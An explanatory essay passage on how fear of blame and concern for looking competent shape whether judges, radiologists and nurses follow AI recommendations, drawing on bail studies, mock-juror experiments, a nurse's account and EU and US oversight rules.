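Experts usually have to answer for a decision even when an AI helped them make it. A recommendation can therefore affect what happens to them if they are wrong, as well as what they believe about a case. If a doctor and the software both miss a tumour, the doctor can point out that the software found nothing either. But if the doctor dismissed a tumour that the software had marked, the patient's lawyer has a record of the ignored warning.

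### The recommendation as a costly default

McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, model a recommendation as a default that is costly to leave. Their expert chooses between a safe action and a risky one, such as detaining or releasing a defendant. Let *D* be the cost of detaining someone who would have behaved well, and *R* the cost of releasing someone who commits misconduct. A judge who cares only about these two costs will release a defendant if

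risk of misconduct ≤ *D* / (*D* + *R*)

Now suppose the algorithm recommends detention. A judge who releases the defendant anyway, and turns out to be wrong, faces an extra personal cost *B*, such as an audit or hostile press coverage. The rule becomes

risk of misconduct ≤ *D* / (*D* + *R* + *B*)

If *R* is four times *D*, the judge will normally release anyone with a risk of up to 20%. If *B* is five times *D*, the limit falls to 10%, so the judge will detain a defendant with a 15% risk despite thinking that release would be better for everyone else. The 15% already includes the algorithm's information, so only the fear of blame has changed the decision. McLaughlin and Spiess add that the extra penalty may also be psychological, because people mind losses more than they value equal gains and may judge both against the recommended action.

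As *B* grows, the judge follows the recommendation more often and uses private information less. The recommendation can then do more harm than good. Suppose an algorithm recommends detaining 100 defendants whose average risk of misconduct is 29%. The judge has private information showing that 60 of them have a risk of only 15% and the other 40 have a risk of 50%. Without the algorithm, the judge would release the 60 and detain the 40, but with it the judge detains all 100 for fear of blame. That prevents nine cases of misconduct but jails 51 more people who would have behaved well. Even if misconduct is four times as bad as a needless detention, the recommendation has made things worse.

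One remedy is for the algorithm to recommend detention less often than it would if its recommendations were binding. Another is to give no recommendation in borderline cases, so that the judge can use private information without overriding a recommendation. Both remedies depend on experts interpreting the recommendation correctly, which the radiologists tested by Agarwal and colleagues often failed to do.

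### Bail recommendations in Kentucky

Recommendations are often introduced with predictions, so it is hard to tell which of the two changed people's decisions. Albright found an exception in Kentucky, where bail judges already had an algorithm's predictions when the state added recommendations.

The algorithm was a checklist that gave each defendant a score from 0 to 24, mostly for criminal history. Scores up to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 or more as high. A court officer telephoned the judge, who decided on bail within a few minutes. The judge could ask for the risk level but did not hear the score. In June 2011 a new law recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk, and made no recommendation for high-risk defendants. The checklist stayed the same. About 90% of cases qualified for the lenient recommendation, but before the law, judges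 had granted release without money bail in only 32%.

Albright analysed about 131,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013. After the law, defendants just below the cut-off of 14 were 12.7 percentage points more likely to avoid money bail than those just above it. Part of this gap came from the "moderate" label and differences in the defendants' records, but these had existed before the law, when the gap was 6.5 points. The 6.2-point increase was therefore due to something the law had changed.

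The law also required officers to tell judges the risk level, which might have influenced judges who had not asked for it before. To allow for this, Albright looked at the border between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation does not. From this she estimated that judges had already been using the risk level in about 80% of cases. By that estimate, the recommendation alone increased lenient decisions for marginal cases by 4.6 to 6.2 percentage points. This is a rise of 30–40%, because only 16% of defendants just above the cut-off avoided money bail. The estimate is somewhat rough because she had less than three months of data from before the law.

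Albright also looked at people accused of minor offences who had a score of 0. Their low risk was obvious, so a judge could hardly have learned anything new from the label. Even so, the share who avoided money bail rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%.

If recommendations mattered only for the information they carry, they should have had no effect here. Albright concludes that they made leniency less risky for judges. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, quotes her as saying that "some of the blame for a lenient choice may go to the legislature". In the earlier formula, following the recommendation reduces *R*. If *R* falls from four times *D* to twice *D*, the judge will release defendants with a risk of up to 33% instead of 20%.

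The study is stronger evidence that recommendations change decisions than that fear of blame is the reason. Even without new information about risk or a fear of blame, judges may have followed the recommendations because they accepted the legislature's view of how to weigh jail against misconduct, or because agreeing was easier than giving a reason for overriding. Judges facing re-election provide more direct evidence of the effect of blame. They were more willing to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, which would be hard to explain by convenience.

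The effect on jails may have been small. A brief from the American Constitution Society (2018) found that reforms in Kentucky and Virginia had little or no effect on incarceration rates, and that judges varied greatly in how closely they followed the tools. Money bail can become less common without much change in the number of people in jail, because many defendants who get money bail pay it and go home. If 15 more defendants in every 100 avoid money bail, but 12 of them would have paid it, only three fewer people stay in jail.

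### How mock jurors judge a missed finding

In an American malpractice case, the patient must show that the doctor breached a duty of care, broadly by doing less than a competent colleague would have done, and that this caused harm. In an experiment with more than 1,300 participants, Michael Bernstein and colleagues found that people considered radiologists more culpable for missing an abnormality if an AI had detected it, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). Bernstein said that missing an abnormality the AI had detected could be worse for a radiologist than missing it without any AI.

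Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes the team's next experiment, published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, which tested whether the order of work matters. In it, 282 mock jurors considered a hypothetical malpractice case in which a radiologist failed to report an abnormality that the AI had flagged. Nearly 75% of jurors found a breach of duty when the radiologist had read the scan only once, after the AI flagged it, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read it both before and after seeing the AI's result. If the two groups were equal in size, the 95% confidence interval for this difference is about 11 to 33 percentage points.

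The radiologist made the same mistake in both versions, so the jurors were responding to how carefully the radiologist seemed to have worked. Reading twice gave only partial protection, since a majority of jurors still found a breach. A second reading also takes time, and the analysis by Liu and colleagues suggests that the order that is easier to defend in court may be less accurate. A hospital that chose its procedure to reduce lawsuits could therefore end up with slightly worse diagnoses.

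Mock juries are a weak guide to real verdicts. Real jurors hear opposing expert witnesses, receive instructions from a judge and argue with each other before deciding. Most malpractice claims never reach a jury, and a breach of duty leads to damages only if it caused the harm. According to the managed care journal AJMC (2026), nobody knows whether reading the images twice would protect a radiologist when the AI had missed the abnormality too. The experiment didn't measure whether radiologists change their decisions because of what they expect jurors to think.

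It is also unclear how much following an AI's advice protects doctors from liability. Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor who had accepted or rejected an AI's advice. When the AI recommended standard treatment, accepting its advice reduced the doctor's risk of liability. When it recommended something unusual, rejecting its advice in favour of standard treatment brought no similar benefit. Doctors therefore have the clearest legal reason to follow an AI when it recommends standard treatment.

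Telling jurors how often the AI is wrong may make it legally safer for radiologists to override it. In an interview with AJMC (2026), Bernstein said that people in his team's other experiments were more sympathetic to the radiologist when they knew the AI's error rate. When most flags are false alarms, a radiologist who dismisses one is usually right, but a juror who hears about only one flag and one tumour can't tell that.

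### Concern about looking less able

Fear of blame pushes experts to follow AI recommendations, but wanting to look competent can make them less willing to do so. A doctor who always agrees with the software may worry that colleagues will wonder what the doctor contributes.

In the experiment reported in *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (Almog, 2025), 220 online participants sorted blurred images into 16 categories over 50 rounds. In each round, they chose a category, saw the recommendation of an AI that was right 85% of the time, and could switch to its answer. They could earn a bonus, which depended only on accuracy, and everyone had to join a short video call afterward to learn whether they had won it. Half knew in advance that the caller would also review how often they had switched to the AI's answer and compare this with the average.

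| | Ordinary call | Call reviewing AI use |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's answer, all rounds | 44.0% | 39.5% |
| Switched when the AI disagreed with them | 78.7% | 71.8% |
| Final answer correct | 80.9% | 78.2% |

Participants who expected a review used the AI less and made more mistakes, although the review couldn't affect their pay. AI use fell by 4.5 points and accuracy by 2.7 points, so the recommendations they turned down must have been right about 60 percentage points more often than the answers they kept. More of them also said they felt uncomfortable about the call (42, compared with 27 in the other group).

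The participants were not experts, and recognising a blurred knife takes little professional skill. Radiologists might care more about looking competent, because colleagues respect them for their ability to read scans. But workplaces can also make AI use respectable. Almog cites a study of child protection workers by Grimon and Mills (2025), in which managers encouraged staff to consult an algorithm during team meetings and trained them to understand what information they had that the algorithm lacked. Decisions improved, though the study cannot show that this was because staff felt less embarrassed.

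The same expert can follow AI advice in one situation to avoid blame and reject it in another to look competent. A doctor may order a scan that seems unnecessary because the software recommended it and a missed tumour could lead to a lawsuit. In front of colleagues, the same doctor may reject good advice on a diagnosis that a specialist is expected to know. These errors harm different patients, so one doesn't offset the other.

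Almog points out that an AI's recommendation leaves a lasting record, unlike a colleague's remark in a meeting. This record can strengthen the motive to override the AI, because a manager can see from it who relies on the software, and the motive to follow the AI, because a lawyer can see who ignored it. Counting how often staff follow or override the AI may therefore change their decisions. Staff would have less reason to aim for a respectable-looking rate if their employer reviewed whether the overrides were right.

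### A nurse who refused an order

The Kentucky judges could override a recommendation by saying a few words to the court officer, such as "flight risk", but the recommendation still changed their decisions. Overriding can be much harder for someone with less authority. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes Adam Hart, a nurse in Nevada who was helping in an emergency department when an elderly woman arrived with dangerously low blood pressure. The hospital's AI system raised a sepsis alert. The charge nurse, who was directing the other nurses, followed protocol and told Hart to start intravenous fluids.

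Hart saw that the woman had a dialysis catheter below her collarbone, which meant her kidneys were failing. He warned that a large amount of fluid could end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to give it anyway because of the alert, and he refused. A doctor who had overheard the argument ordered dopamine, which raises blood pressure without adding fluid.

The hospital would not comment on the case but said that AI "supports, not supersedes" its staff's judgement. That may well be its policy, but the alert had become an order by the time it reached Hart, so he had to disobey a colleague to act on his own judgement. He had clear private information, a catheter he could see and point to, but he still depended on a doctor happening to be within earshot. A nurse with only a feeling that something was wrong would have found it harder to refuse.

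This is Hart's account of one case, so it doesn't show how often such conflicts occur or prove that the fluids would have harmed the patient. Other nurses in the article describe less dramatic limits on their discretion. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse in California, estimated that about half of the alerts from a central monitoring team were false alarms, but hospital policy required staff to check each one. Melissa Beebe, also in California, felt that managers saw nurses who questioned a wearable monitor as resistant to technology. The hospital stopped using the monitor after a trial of about a year.

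### What the law asks of human oversight

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Depending on the circumstances, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and detect when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
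- stop the system

Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to give the people who oversee them the necessary training, authority and support. That would cover a nurse like Hart if the law made him responsible for overseeing the system.

The EU has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, including many medical devices (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026).

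The American rule is narrower. It exempts some clinical decision support software from regulation as a medical device, but only if health professionals can independently review the basis for its recommendations and so do not have to rely primarily on them. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains this condition in its guidance on such software, revised in January 2026, and recommends that developers describe the software's purpose, inputs, logic and testing in plain language. The exemption is hard to apply to urgent decisions, because a clinician may have no time to review the basis for a recommendation.

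The exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images, so a mammography tool counts as a device however clear its explanations are. For other software, the rule concerns what a clinician is able to review, so a developer can satisfy it by providing a clear explanation, even if a busy doctor never opens it.

### Whether experts can meet these duties

A hospital can easily give its staff the right to override an AI, but they may not recognise when to do so. Experience did not fully protect the breast radiologists from wrong suggestions, nor did a course on AI fully protect the physicians in Pakistan, so making experts aware of automation bias may not be enough to prevent it.

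Malfunctions are hard to detect for a different reason. A bias like the pneumonia model's shows up only across many cases, so a doctor treating individual patients is poorly placed to notice it, even if the law makes the doctor responsible for doing so.

Independent review is more realistic when checking is quick. If software recommends a lower dose of a drug and cites the patient's kidney function and a guideline, a doctor can confirm both in a minute or two. A language model's page of reasons for a diagnosis takes much longer to check. A regulator reading the software's description might still find both explanations adequate.

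An overseer who catches many errors can still make the results worse. In written cases, the nurses and physicians tested by Choudhury and colleagues rejected 50% of wrong recommendations and 16% of right ones. Suppose they oversaw a system that made 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations, 50 of them wrong. At those rates, they would correct 25 errors and turn 152 right answers into wrong ones. They would probably reject fewer recommendations from such an accurate system. But the problem also occurs outside written cases. Angelova and colleagues found that 90% of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it.

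A regulator could ask for evidence of how well people oversee an AI. A hospital, for example, could test its staff on past cases in which some of the AI's recommendations are known to be wrong, with errors about as frequent as in their normal work. It would then report how many wrong recommendations and how many right ones the staff rejected. If they introduced more errors than they corrected, the hospital would have to change the procedure, perhaps by having people check only the cases in which the AI is least confident.

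The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. With some exceptions, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. But both know that the AI proposed the match, so it could mislead both of them.

Oversight duties also affect who takes the blame. Elish, one of the researchers who studied the nurses at Duke, uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed for an automated system's failure despite having little control over it. A doctor who approves 100 recommendations a day could be in this position. The hospital chose the software and set the pace of work, but the doctor's name is on each decision. If the hospital and the developer shared liability for errors that a doctor could not reasonably have caught, they would have more reason to test the system and to give the doctor enough time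 to check its recommendations.
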